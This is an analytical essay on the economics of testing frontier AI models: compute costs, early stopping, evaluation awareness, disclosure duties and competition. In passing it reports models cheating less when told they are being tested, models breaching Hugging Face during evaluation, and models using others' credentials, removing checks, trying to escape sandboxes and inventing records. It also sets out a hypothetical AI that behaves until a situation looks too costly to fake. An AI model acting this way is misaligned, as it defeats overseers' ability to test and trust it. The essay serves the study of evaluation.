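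Longer tasks need far more tokens. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes AISI's analysis of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human expert a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long task. On these rough figures, doubling the length of a task more than triples the tokens. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, 300 attempts would cost $1,500 for a task that needs a million tokens and $1.5 million for one that needs a billion. Even if all 300 attempts failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%.

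Testers usually limit how much computing an agent may use on each attempt, which cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising these limits changes how capable agents appear and how fast the most advanced models seem to improve. The Decoder explains that more computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. On HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, every model stopped improving within the standard limit. A low score under a tight limit is therefore weaker evidence of safety in cybersecurity than in medicine.

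AISI suggests looking for the budget at which each success takes the fewest tokens. Suppose an agent succeeds in 1% of attempts with a million tokens, 40% with 10 million and 50% with 100 million. A success then takes an average of 100 million, 25 million or 200 million tokens, so the middle budget is the most efficient. Testing with that budget shows most of the agent's ability without much waste, but a well-funded attacker might still pay for the largest one, in which case the tester would have underestimated what that attacker could do.

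Some tests are inexpensive for a large developer. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a public leaderboard whose 21,730 agent runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. But running a leading model once on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, can cost $2,829. In another project, identical tasks cost up to 33 times as much in one software set-up as in another. These prices can keep a university laboratory from running the tests, but they are less likely to stop a company that is training such models.

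Good test material can be harder to obtain than computing power. Many models now score highly on routine cyber tests, and when every model scores about 95%, further runs only measure that score more precisely. Karbasi adds that such scores may mean companies are training on the benchmark. Axios reports that the testing company EquiStamp received a request for a harder cyber benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, thirty flaws would cost $1.5 million to $3 million, and a model that failed to exploit any of them might still succeed with up to about 10% of similar flaws.

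METR, which rates models by the length of the tasks they can finish, is short of very long tasks. Someone has to write them, and human experts have to complete them so that testers know how long they take. If an expert costs $100 an hour and three experts try each task, their work on twenty month-long tasks of 160 hours each would cost $960,000 and take a month or more, during which a developer might finish a better model.

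### Stopping when another trial adds little

Testers can offset some of these costs by skipping trials that would tell them little. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a free tool that AISI developed for this purpose. Testers usually fix the number of trials in advance and run every task equally often, even after the answer for some tasks is clear. Optstop instead determines during the evaluation whether to continue.

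After each batch of trials, it calculates a *credible interval*, a range that should contain the model's true success rate with a chosen probability, normally 97%. Let the interval run from θ_L to θ_U, so that its width is W = θ_U − θ_L. Optstop stops when

W < δ,

where δ is a width that the tester chooses. A δ of 0.05 means that the estimate should be within about 2.5 percentage points of the truth. Optstop also stops if the interval has almost ceased to shrink, since more trials would then add little. It applies these rules to the repetitions of each task and to whole groups of tasks, which leaves more of the budget for uncertain results.

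Pilditch tried the method in nine settings, which combined three kinds of score with low, medium and high performance. In each, he ran all of the roughly 2,000 planned trials and recorded where optstop would have stopped. It would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the trials, and 81% on average. Stopping early would have changed scores by an average of 0.6 points out of 100, and by 2.2 at most. Optstop would have skipped the most trials when scores were on a continuous scale, because each such score carries more information than a pass or a fail.

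Developers testing agents will probably see smaller savings. Each setting had about 200 tasks with ten repetitions, which left many runs to cut, whereas a tester may manage only one or two attempts at a week-long task. The experiments also used public benchmarks and some old models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo.

One success at a dangerous task can matter more than hundreds of failures, so when the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with δ. If a model has failed n independent trials in a row, the top of a 97% interval is roughly 3.5/n. The ordinary rule would end testing after about 70 failures, and the stricter rule after about 350. A success rate of 1% would still be possible after 350 failures, so a developer worried about rarer successes would have to choose a much smaller δ.

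The tester's choice of δ corresponds to a firm's choice of precision in the economic models, but optstop does not determine what δ should be. A firm in those models keeps testing as long as a better decision is worth more than the next trial costs. Suppose a developer will add safeguards if its model succeeds at a dangerous task more than 20% of the time. If the interval for the success rate runs from 2% to 13%, the width rule requires more trials, although the developer already knows enough to decide. If it runs from 18% to 22%, the rule ends the test even though the rate could still be on either side of 20%. Pilditch points out that another family of stopping rules ends a test once the evidence clearly favours one hypothesis, which better suits a firm with a fixed threshold.

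Savings do not necessarily lead to better tests. A developer that needs 81% fewer trials could test about five times as many kinds of task on the same budget, or it could keep the money. In the example with the steep cost, making every test 80% cheaper would raise the firm's chosen sensitivity only from 0.30 to 0.36. With the original cost of 5q², the firm would buy a perfect test after the same saving.

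### When a model recognises the test

More trials cannot remove an error that comes from evaluation awareness. Suppose it shifts a result by an unknown amount, typically 20 percentage points in either direction. If the failure rate is near 50%, 100 trials add a sampling error of 5 points, and the variance of the total error is 20² + 5² = 425. With 10,000 trials, the sampling error is 0.5 points and the variance is 20² + 0.5² = 400.25. The extra trials reduce the variance by only 6%, compared with 99% if there were no shift.

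A shift of 20 percentage points between tests and real use is realistic. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar real use. One test measured whether models respect warnings, and the researchers compared its results with anonymised records from OpenAI's programming tool, Codex. All six models did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The test therefore made the models look more dangerous than they were, whereas the usual fear is that models behave better when they recognise a test.

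The models mentioned being tested in their written reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Their understanding of the test's purpose seems to have mattered more. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought it should resist malicious instructions hidden in the material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because it treated the warning as one of those instructions.

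Hsu and Arnesen then ran an experiment to find the cause of the difference. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's true purpose moved its results substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose moved them substantially in the other. The researchers matched tests to real cases only approximately and studied only six models. Still, a developer that finds such a gap can measure and correct for it when the hazard also appears in ordinary use, but not when the hazard is a catastrophic act that has never happened.

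Other models may react to the mention of a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% after the author added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work "very tentative", since it took only a couple of days and tested only one added line.

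Realistic tests seem to get harder to build as models improve. Infobae reports OpenAI's view that each generation is better at noticing invented data or inconsistent replies from simulated tools, so an environment that seemed realistic to one model may look artificial to the next. This can happen even in simulations built from real conversations. According to thezvi, OpenAI also found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. A developer may therefore have to spend more each year just to keep its tests equally informative.

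### What a situation would have cost to fake

*If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?*, an essay on the limits of evaluation, extends this problem to a hypothetical AI system that is capable, has harmful goals and plans strategically. The system can estimate how much its present situation would have cost to fake and judge whether anyone testing it would plausibly have spent that much, so it does not need to look for flaws in the test. It behaves exactly as its makers want until it finds a situation that would have been too expensive to fake.

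An AI system asked whether to misuse a nuclear arsenal would assume it was being tested, because a tester can write that question in a minute. But suppose the system were helping a leading AI company build its next model, with access to years of consistent research data, internal messages and working computers. An outsider could hardly afford to fake all that, and the system would need to find only one mistake in a relevant detail to recognize the test.

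A tester with $10 million could run 10,000 tests at $1,000 each. If the system also meets 100 real situations of the same kind, about 99% of the cases it sees are tests, and it has good reason to behave. If each convincing fake costs $5 million, the tester can afford only two, and about 98% of the cases are real. Tests of the most consequential work may be the hardest to afford, because that work tends to involve the most real information.

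The essay considers several countermeasures. Developers could restrict what a model can see, but if they did so only during tests, the model would know from having full access that it was not being tested. Restricting access everywhere would make the model less useful. Developers could also plant mistakes in real environments so that mistakes were no longer evidence of a test, but they could not safely plant them in information the model needs for its work. They could ask the model not to investigate whether it is being tested and treat any attempt as a warning sign, though the model would find out anyway in the course of some tasks.

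According to the essay, testing models on work the organisation really does is more promising. An AI company already has the data and the projects, so it can build a realistic test of sabotage far more cheaply than an outsider can. Someone still has to disconnect the test from its real consequences without leaving traces the model could notice. If every real use came with N indistinguishable tests, the odds would be about N to 1 that a system misbehaving at random would first do so in a test rather than in real use, but developers are unlikely to test every use even once.

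The argument is conditional, and the essay does not claim that such systems are likely. It also offers no proof that a convincing fake becomes harder to produce as the stakes rise. The models that Hsu and Arnesen studied often misunderstood the tests they recognised, which is far from the careful planning the essay describes. For today's systems, the essay identifies a possible limit on what testing can prove about the worst case, but ordinary tests can still find careless or clumsy misbehaviour.

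### Tests that cause harm

Running a test can itself be dangerous. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was breached in July 2026 while OpenAI was evaluating its models' cyber abilities. Axios reports that the models carried out the breach autonomously.

The risk of such an accident is part of a test's cost. Suppose the original example's test, which costs 5q², also has a 0.05q chance of an accident that costs the firm 10 and outsiders 20. The firm expects to lose 0.5q from accidents, so the test is worth 2.5q to it instead of 3q, and it chooses a sensitivity of 0.25 instead of 0.3. Outsiders expect to lose another 1q, which the firm ignores. If the firm will release the system unless an alarm stops it, the test is still worth 17.5q to society instead of 19q. Society would therefore want safer tests rather than fewer tests. But the firm has too little reason to pay for better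 containment, because it bears only a third of an accident's cost.

Containment also makes tests less realistic. Cutting off the internet keeps an agent away from real companies, but it also removes much of what the agent would encounter in real use and may reveal to the agent that it is being tested. When Canal raised the price of unpublished software flaws, one AI company replied that its model could search the open internet for new ones. That would be cheaper and more realistic, but the model would be searching other people's systems for weaknesses. Chan said that earlier testing, tighter sandboxes and monitoring all help, but that it is hard to build a secure box for something "much smarter than you".

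### Whether past spending explains poor measurement

A critic can accept that measurement is difficult today and still blame weak motives, because today's methods depend on developers' past spending on research. Suppose a research programme would halve the cost of the test in the original example, from 5q² to 2.5q². The firm would raise its sensitivity from 0.3 to 0.6, and its gain after testing costs would rise from 0.45 to 0.9, so it would pay at most 0.45 for the programme. If the firm releases after every clean result, society's gain after testing costs would rise from 5.25 to 10.5, so the programme would be worth 5.25 to society. If the programme cost 1, no firm in this position would fund it alone, and some years later the firm could truthfully say that better tests were too expensive.

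Rivals could also copy the new methods, which would further weaken each firm's motive. A government institute developed optstop and gave it away, which fits this account, although developers may have similar unpublished tools. Chan makes a related point about outside testers, who depend on companies to give them access voluntarily. He thinks short testing periods, limited access and expensive benchmarks are all "downstream of this problem". A developer needs no scientific advance to lift a limit on how often testers may use its model.

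Returns to testing for failures and dangerous abilities may be diminishing, but there is also evidence that they are still well above zero. Infobae reports that OpenAI gives auditing agents large amounts of computing to search for failures. These agents found models that had used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, tried to leave an isolated environment and invented records without telling the user. When AISI tested for dangerous abilities with larger budgets, the additional computing revealed more of what agents could do.

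Past spending explains evaluation awareness less well. Even if developers had invested generously in realistic tests five years ago, those tests would have become much less useful as models got better at recognising them. Developers might have gained more from studying the internal workings of models, or from measuring how well a model can hide its aims. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, proposes the second approach. A clean audit is weak evidence about a model's aims if the model can often recognise audits and can conceal its reasoning from monitors, but stronger evidence if the model demonstrably lacks those abilities. However, a model that can hide its aims might also hide how well it can do so, so these measurements depend on elicitation too.

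## Do disclosure duties and liability reduce testing?

Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts that firms will hide bad results when they can, and test less when they cannot hide them. The first prediction is easier to check, because regulators keep records of what firms report. Checking the second requires a count of the tests firms ran, which few industries keep. Drug development comes closest, because companies must register most trials before starting them.

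### Drug trials before and after reporting duties

In 2007 Congress required drug companies to publish the designs and results of most trials beyond the earliest phase. The law set fines of $10,000 a day, but regulators did not enforce it. Drugs that never won approval were exempt until 2017, when a new rule ended the exemption and clarified the deadlines.

Companies did withhold some failed results when they could. *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* (Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, 2025) examines Phase 2 trials, which test a drug on up to several hundred patients. Between 2010 and 2016, companies reported 85% of successful trials within two years of completion, but only 60% of unsuccessful ones. After the 2017 rule, the figures rose to 92% and 75%. Competition also seems to discourage reporting. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the economist Jennifer Kao examined more than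 147,000 trials and found that companies were less likely to report results on time, or at all, if a competitor was developing a drug for the same condition.

Some failures to report results probably have more mundane causes. Medical Xpress (2020) describes a study in *The Lancet* that found sponsors reported only 41% of clinical trials promptly and left one in three unreported. Universities, hospitals and governments broke the rules far more often than companies did, although they had less money at stake.

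Registration may also have led researchers to report results more honestly. FDAnews' *NIH Study Tracks Clinical Trials Outcomes to Preregistration Requirement* reports on 55 large trials funded by the US government's heart, lung and blood institute. Of the 30 published before researchers had to register trials in advance, 17 showed a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published afterwards. A likely reason is that researchers who have declared their aims cannot later pick whichever outcome looks best. But other changes over those decades may explain part of the drop. The comparison covers only what the trials found, so it cannot show whether researchers ran fewer trials.

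Two studies do measure the amount of testing. In *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024) followed 6,537 drug projects at 1,056 companies from 2002 to 2012. Because a financial crisis began soon after the 2007 law, they compared diseases that the law affected to different degrees, rather than just the years before and after it. Leading medical journals had announced a registration rule in 2004, which led academic researchers to disclose more about their trials. The 2007 law therefore changed less for diseases that academics studied heavily than for diseases studied mostly by companies.

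Companies cut back more where the law changed more. For each 20-point increase in the companies' share of projects on a disease, the number of new projects fell by 6.5%. The yearly chance that a company would suspend a project rose by about half a percentage point, from an average of 11%. These effects are modest, but they are in the direction Polinsky and Shavell predict.

The 2017 rule was followed by larger changes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the median length of a company's Phase 2 trial rose from about 700 days to about 900. Before the rule, companies followed nearly 70% of Phase 1 trials with another trial of the same drug within a year, and afterwards less than half. Cancer trials that had been running for two years had fewer than four active sites on average, down from about eight. (A site is a hospital or clinic that recruits and treats patients.)

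This is a before-and-after comparison, so rising costs or new trial methods could explain part of the slowdown. But trials run by universities and other non-commercial sponsors slowed down little if at all, although the share reported within two years rose even more, from about 20% to about 60%. If the paperwork had caused the delays, it should have delayed these trials too.

### Fear of bad news, or learning from rivals

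Both studies find less or slower testing after a duty to disclose, but neither attributes this to fear of bad results. Hsu and colleagues think companies learned from their rivals' failures. Before 2007, a company was less likely to suspend a project if its rivals had suspended similar ones, presumably because it faced less competition. After the law, it became more likely to suspend its own project too, especially if its drugs had been making little progress. A company that merely feared its own results would have no particular reason to react to its rivals' failures.

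Cunningham and colleagues find that companies also wait for results they expect to see soon. After 2017, a company was less likely to start a Phase 2 trial when many related trials had finished but not yet reported. This resembles the earlier game in which two AI developers share one hazard and each hopes the other will pay for the test. So the drug evidence supports the view that firms profit from ignorance no better than it supports the view that rivals affect testing.

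The learning explanation is weaker for the 2007 law. Cunningham and colleagues note that the law did not require disclosure of results for drugs that never won approval, and rivals would learn most from those failures. Hsu and colleagues reply, in effect, that disclosure rose sharply anyway, and that companies and academics submitted detailed results for about 70% of trials.

Unlike AI developers, drug companies also cannot sell a product without testing it. A drug company that cancels a trial usually gives up the drug, whereas an AI developer can run a weaker test and still release its model. Fewer trials can even accompany safer products. Hsu and colleagues found that reports of serious harm to patients fell for companies working on the diseases most affected by the law, perhaps because those companies had dropped their weakest drugs earlier.

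Companies may have more reason to avoid learning about a drug's dangers once it is on sale. Ben-Shahar (2005), in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, argues that liability can discourage research at this stage, because past customers learn from a recall whom to sue. Nobody had sued Bayer over its cholesterol drug Baycol before the company recalled it, and nearly 15,000 lawsuits followed within a year. This shows that finding a danger can be very expensive, but not that Bayer or anyone else tested less to avoid finding one.

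### Chemicals and the duty to report a risk

American chemicals law comes close to the conditions under which a company should benefit from not knowing a chemical's risks. According to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a company that obtains information suggesting a "substantial risk" from a chemical must tell the agency immediately. But companies have no general duty to look for such risks. EPA can make a rule requiring tests of an existing chemical after finding that the data are inadequate and that testing is necessary, according to its *Data Development and Information Collection to Assess Risks*.

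The law was no stricter about new chemicals before Congress reformed it in 2016. The campaign group EDF complained that EPA could order tests only after showing that a chemical might pose a risk, which is hard to do without test data. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, said that missing data matter most for chemicals unlike any already studied.

EPA (1991) reported that companies had said the very high fines for late reporting discouraged them from searching their files for old studies they should have submitted. The agency did not change its interpretation of the law, but it set up a one-time programme to encourage such searches. The companies' statements are weak evidence because they had an obvious interest in lower fines. The statements were also about searching for old results, not running new experiments.

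The number of reports cannot settle whether disclosure duties reduce testing either. EPA had received 19,250 of these notices by November 2013 and 25,222 by mid-December 2025, or about 500 more a year. A company sends in no notices if it tests nothing or if all its chemicals are harmless. An increase could mean that companies were testing more, reporting more honestly or selling more dangerous chemicals.

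European law removes much of a company's choice about whether to test. Under the European Union's REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical a year must generally submit data on its hazards, and larger volumes require more data. The company cannot legally keep selling the chemical if it avoids the required tests. Comparing European and American testing would not isolate the effect of disclosure, because REACH requires testing as well as disclosure.

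### Environmental self-audits

Many companies check their own factories for violations of environmental law. Some American states give these audits *privilege*, which keeps the reports out of court, or give the company *immunity* from penalties for violations that it finds, discloses and corrects. If companies avoid audits because they fear what they will find, these protections should lead to more audits.

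Khanna and Widyawati (2011), in *Fostering Regulatory Compliance*, tested whether privilege and immunity affect auditing, using data on factories owned by large companies in the S&P 500. They measured whether a company had an audit programme, so their study concerns testing itself and not only reporting. Neither privilege nor immunity had a statistically significant effect. Factories in states with privilege laws were less likely to comply with the Clean Air Act, although factories that audited themselves were more likely to comply.

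The same study found more auditing among companies that faced a greater threat of liability under Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up contaminated land. This result fits the theory, because Superfund liability is largely strict, and in the earlier examples a strictly liable firm gained from knowing its risk. The result also contradicts the idea that the threat of liability always discourages firms from investigating their risks.

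The failure to find an effect from privilege and immunity is less conclusive. The data recorded only whether a company had a programme, so they could not show whether protected companies audited more thoroughly. State laws also do not generally bind federal regulators, so companies may have kept much of their original fear. Other research on state industries from 1989 to 2003 linked privilege and limited immunity to lower toxic pollution, and sweeping immunity to higher toxic pollution. It attributed the improvement to more auditing, but it measured pollution and inspections, not audits.

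Better data are rare because EPA does not require companies to say whether they audit. *Firm Decision-making Structure and Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Evans, Liu and Stafford, 2012) uses data from Michigan, where a company must announce an audit in advance to qualify for immunity. It matches the notices from 1998 to 2003 with 730 facilities owned by 171 companies. About 90% of the companies audited either all of their facilities in the state or none. This suggests that many companies decide once whether to audit all their facilities, instead of weighing what an audit of each one might reveal. But all of the companies had the same legal protection, so the data cannot show how many would have audited without it.

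Protection can also produce disclosures that look better than they are. Since 1995 EPA has reduced fines for companies that promptly report and fix violations they discover themselves. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared these violations with those EPA found through ordinary enforcement, and questioned the agency's claims of success because the self-reported violations tended to be minor. Companies may have looked for small problems, or found large ones and not reported them, and data on disclosures cannot show which happened.

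| Study | Does it measure testing or reporting? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | Testing | 6.5% fewer new drug projects where the 2007 law changed more |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Both | More failures reported, and slower trials |
| Khanna and Widyawati | Testing, as having an audit programme or not | No significant effect of privilege or immunity |
| Evans and colleagues | Testing, as announced audits | Most companies audit all their sites or none |
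| Pfaff and Sanchirico | Reporting | Companies mostly disclose minor violations |

### Information practices at AI developers

There is no public register of the tests that AI developers run, so researchers cannot yet repeat the drug studies for AI. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, 2025) instead uses the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries to identify four kinds of practice that can hide risks.

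- *Information generation* means influencing what research takes place and how. An AI developer could decide not to fund a study of whether novices can follow its model's advice in a laboratory.
- *Information visibility* means controlling who sees the results, inside the company as well as outside. A developer could keep a worrying result from the staff who decide on a release.
- *Perceived information credibility* means shaping how much people trust the evidence. A developer could dismiss an outsider's demonstration as unrealistic while presenting its own clean result as solid.
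- *Information acknowledgment* means avoiding or limiting recognition of a risk. A developer could describe strong evidence of a hazard as preliminary for as long as possible.

The AI examples in this list are hypothetical. Ezell and Bucknall say that developers may have incentives to preclude, conceal or distort information. Companies in other industries have acted on such incentives, but we can't tell from that history how often AI developers do. The theory of profitable ignorance is mainly about whether companies generate information, since a company that tests a great deal can still engage in the other practices.

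The available data on AI research cover what companies publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examines 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the company papers dealt with high-stakes issues in real use, such as persuasion, medical advice or copyright. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have commercial reasons to avoid findings that might hurt sales or attract regulators.

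But the universities, which had no such product to sell, devoted only 6% of their papers to the same issues. Most of the neglect must therefore have other causes, perhaps including the universities' poor access to data from real use. The companies were also concentrating more of their research on alignment and on testing before release, so they do not seem to be avoiding knowledge in general. Published papers are a poor guide to internal work, though, because a company may study medical errors intensively and publish nothing about them.

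Some researchers expect disclosure to make developers more careful. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that a duty to report the results of safety evaluations could deter developers from rushing at the expense of safety, and could let outside experts check what developers claim. This is plausible if developers would run the tests anyway, but the drug evidence suggests that the duty might lead them to run fewer.

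### Safeguards without a firm finding

In the earlier example of a negligent firm judged by what it actually knew, ignorance was profitable because it let the firm avoid paying for a safeguard. Several AI developers have instead paid for safeguards before establishing that their models needed them.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which included stronger security against theft of the model and measures to stop people from using it to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company wrote that it had not determined whether the model had definitely passed the capability threshold for these protections, but that it could not rule this out, as it had been able to for earlier models. It added that dangerous abilities are hard to evaluate and that reaching a conclusion takes longer as models approach a threshold.

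OpenAI did something similar in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. In the system card, the safety document published with the release, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as "High" risk as a precaution and added the corresponding safeguards. In February 2026 it took the same approach with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it classified as "High" for cybersecurity.

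In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical" for cybersecurity. It rated the model "Critical" about a month later, in September.

One explanation for these decisions is that safeguards cost less than finding out for certain whether a model was over a threshold. Suppose a developer believes its model has a 30% chance of being over a threshold. Safeguards would cost $20 million, including sales lost when they block harmless requests. Releasing the model without safeguards would cost the developer $200 million on average if the model is over the threshold. Without further testing, the developer should buy the safeguards, because $20 million is less than the expected loss of $60 million (30% of $200 million).

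A perfect test would save the developer the $20 million cost of safeguards in the 70% of cases where the model is under the threshold. The test is therefore worth 0.7 × $20 million = $14 million, and if it costs more than that, the developer should adopt the safeguards without testing. The test becomes less valuable as models improve and are more likely to be over the threshold. At a 90% chance of being over, it would be worth only $2 million, because it would almost always confirm that the developer needed the safeguards.

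The other explanation is that the developer takes precautions to avoid a definite finding. Suppose that proof of a hazard would cost this developer another $30 million in legal exposure and regulators' demands, while a precautionary rating would not. The test has a 30% chance of producing that proof, so the value of testing falls by $9 million, to $5 million. If the test costs $10 million, the developer will now decline it, although it would have paid for it without the added exposure. It will install the same safeguards as a developer that found the test too expensive, and it can give the same explanation. In Ezell and Bucknall's terms, it would be limiting its acknowledgment of the risk.

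How much a developer gains from leaving the matter open depends on the wording of its commitments. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) quotes Anthropic's promise to notify the US government "if a model requires stronger protections than the ASL-2 Standard". (ASL-2 is the level below the one Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4.) It is unclear whether a model "requires" stronger protections if Anthropic applies them only as a precaution. Google DeepMind's policy says that it aims to share information with governments if a model reaches a critical level of capability and poses an unmitigated material risk. Under that wording, a developer that is unsure whether its model has reached that level but has good safeguards might have nothing to report.

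The three public announcements of precaution are some evidence against the second explanation. A company that says it cannot rule out that its model would help with biological weapons has already given customers, regulators and lawyers much of the bad news. But that admission may be less damaging in court than a finding that the model does help, particularly where liability depends on what the company knew.

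### Telling the two explanations apart

If cost is the reason, developers should settle their doubts where safeguards are expensive and leave them open where safeguards are cheap. The few known cases fit this pattern. Leaving a "Critical" rating in doubt is far more expensive for OpenAI than leaving a "High" one in doubt, because "Critical" safeguards also apply during development. OpenAI did not settle whether ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex were "High", but it did settle whether Astra was "Critical". However, it had a commercial reason to find out what Astra could do. A developer that resolved an equally expensive doubt about biological weapons would therefore provide better evidence.

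A change in the rules would reveal more about whether developers avoid findings. Suppose a government attached the same reporting duties and legal consequences to a precautionary rating as to a definite finding. In the example, the developer that feared a finding would now pay the extra $30 million unless it could show that its model was under the threshold. A perfect test would save it, on average, $14 million on safeguards and another 0.7 × $30 million = $21 million by clearing harmless models. The value of the test would rise from $5 million to $35 million, so the developer would buy it even at $20 million. A developer for which a finding carried no extra cost would still value the test at $14 million and decline it at that price. A sudden rise in decisive tests after such a change would therefore suggest that developers had been avoiding findings.

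Until a government makes such a change, an outside body could offer to pay for and run a decisive test. A developer that had skipped the test only because of its price should accept, unless the delay or the risk of leaking secrets outweighed the benefit of the test. If the outside body had dealt with both problems, a refusal would be suspicious. Acceptance would be weaker evidence, because the developer in the example would take a free test even with the extra $30 million at stake, and would refuse only if a finding cost it more than about $47 million.

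Internal records might also let an embedded evaluator see why managers approved or rejected studies that staff proposed to settle whether a model is over a threshold. If managers rejected cheap, quick studies on the advice of lawyers, that would support the view that legal risk reduces testing, whereas rejections because of price or duration would point to cost and time instead.

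## Does competition shorten testing?

Outsiders sometimes learn how long a developer's tests took, though rarely why it skipped a study. If developers lose more by delaying when a rival might launch first, as in several of the games described earlier, testing periods should shrink as competition grows. OpenAI's testing periods shrank between 2023 and 2025, according to people involved. But over the same years the company also released models more often and automated more of its tests, and either change could shorten testing without pressure from rivals.

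### Testing periods since 2023

OpenAI gave safety testers six months with GPT-4, which it released in 2023, according to a Financial Times report summarised in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Testers got one week with GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. The Washington Post first reported this, relying on three unnamed sources, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. The sources said that the leadership had already set the launch date, that the safety team was under pressure to meet it, and that invitations to a launch party went out before the tests began.

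GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, according to a Washington Post article in the Sun Journal. Employees complained about the schedule, although they expected the model to pass. That expectation could explain part of the hurry, because a developer that is nearly sure its model will pass gains little from a longer test, whether or not it has rivals.

OpenAI disputes the account. Futurism's *We basically failed at the process* reports that company spokesperson Lindsey Held said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she conceded that the launch was stressful. One member of the preparedness team called the timing "squeezed", according to Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*, but Futurism reports that a member also said there had been enough time. Outsiders had to wait about three months after the launch to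 judge for themselves, because OpenAI did not publish its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) until August.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside groups had recently had only days to test new models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the report cited eight people familiar with the matter, and links the change to competition. City AM adds that some researchers inside the company thought it no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. If they were right, testing had become less thorough as well as shorter. OpenAI replied that it used automated tools and tested "near final" models. Testing a near-final model saves time, but if training continues after the test, the results may not hold for the version customers receive.

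The complaints had spread by July 2026, when some testers told Axios that they now had days instead of weeks for testing. Axios doesn't name the testers or the developers they meant. It also reports that outside researchers often share a single connection to a model, with a limit on how much they can use it.

A daily token limit can reduce precision as much as a short deadline does. Suppose each attempt at a task uses 10 million tokens and the limit is 500 million tokens a day, which allows 50 attempts a day. In four days a tester can make 200 attempts, and if all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5%. Twenty days would allow 1,000 attempts and lower that bound to 0.3%, as would four days with a limit five times as high. A developer could therefore let outside testers measure the success rate much more precisely without delaying its launch, if it were willing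 to take the computing power from other uses.

SecureBio had four business days with Astra, according to NPR. This is the clearest case of a short testing period for a named model. Two other outside assessments in 2026 were much longer. METR studied data from inside Anthropic for about 11 weeks, according to Scripps News. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo Research has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. But METR was studying how fast Anthropic's research was advancing, and Apollo is studying OpenAI's training, monitoring and internal use of models, so their longer periods do not show that pre-release testing has recovered.

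| Date | What the time covers | Length | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Safety testing of GPT-4 | Six months | Press report |
| May 2024 | Safety testing of GPT-4o | One week | Three unnamed sources |
| April 2025 | Testing of new OpenAI models by staff and outsiders | Days | Eight unnamed people |
| July 2026 | Outside testing at unnamed developers | Days instead of weeks | Unnamed testers |
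| 2026 | SecureBio's access to Astra | Four business days | Press report |
| August to October 2026 | METR's study of Anthropic's research | About 11 weeks | METR's report |
| From November 2026 | Apollo's work inside OpenAI | Four months | Apollo's announcement |

The fall from six months to a week or less is too large for loose definitions to explain. But the early figures are all for OpenAI, so they cannot show whether developers with closer competitors cut their testing more. None of the figures includes staff numbers, computing power or the number of trials.

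### A safety standard that depends on rivals

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could weaken the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer released a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must announce it publicly, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's.

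Safeguards achieve less when the same help is available elsewhere. Suppose that unprotected help from OpenAI's model would cause 10 units of expected harm. If 80% of the people who would misuse it could get the same help from an unprotected rival, OpenAI's safeguards would prevent only 2 units. Testing whether the model needs those safeguards would then be less valuable to society too, so one developer's failure to add safeguards can reduce the value of another's tests.

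The last condition limits how far standards could fall. If every developer adopted the same clause, each could lower its standards only until they were slightly stricter than those of the least careful developer. The clause could also require some additional testing. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" what its competitor has done and share information showing that its own safeguards are stronger, and either would be hard without testing both companies' models.

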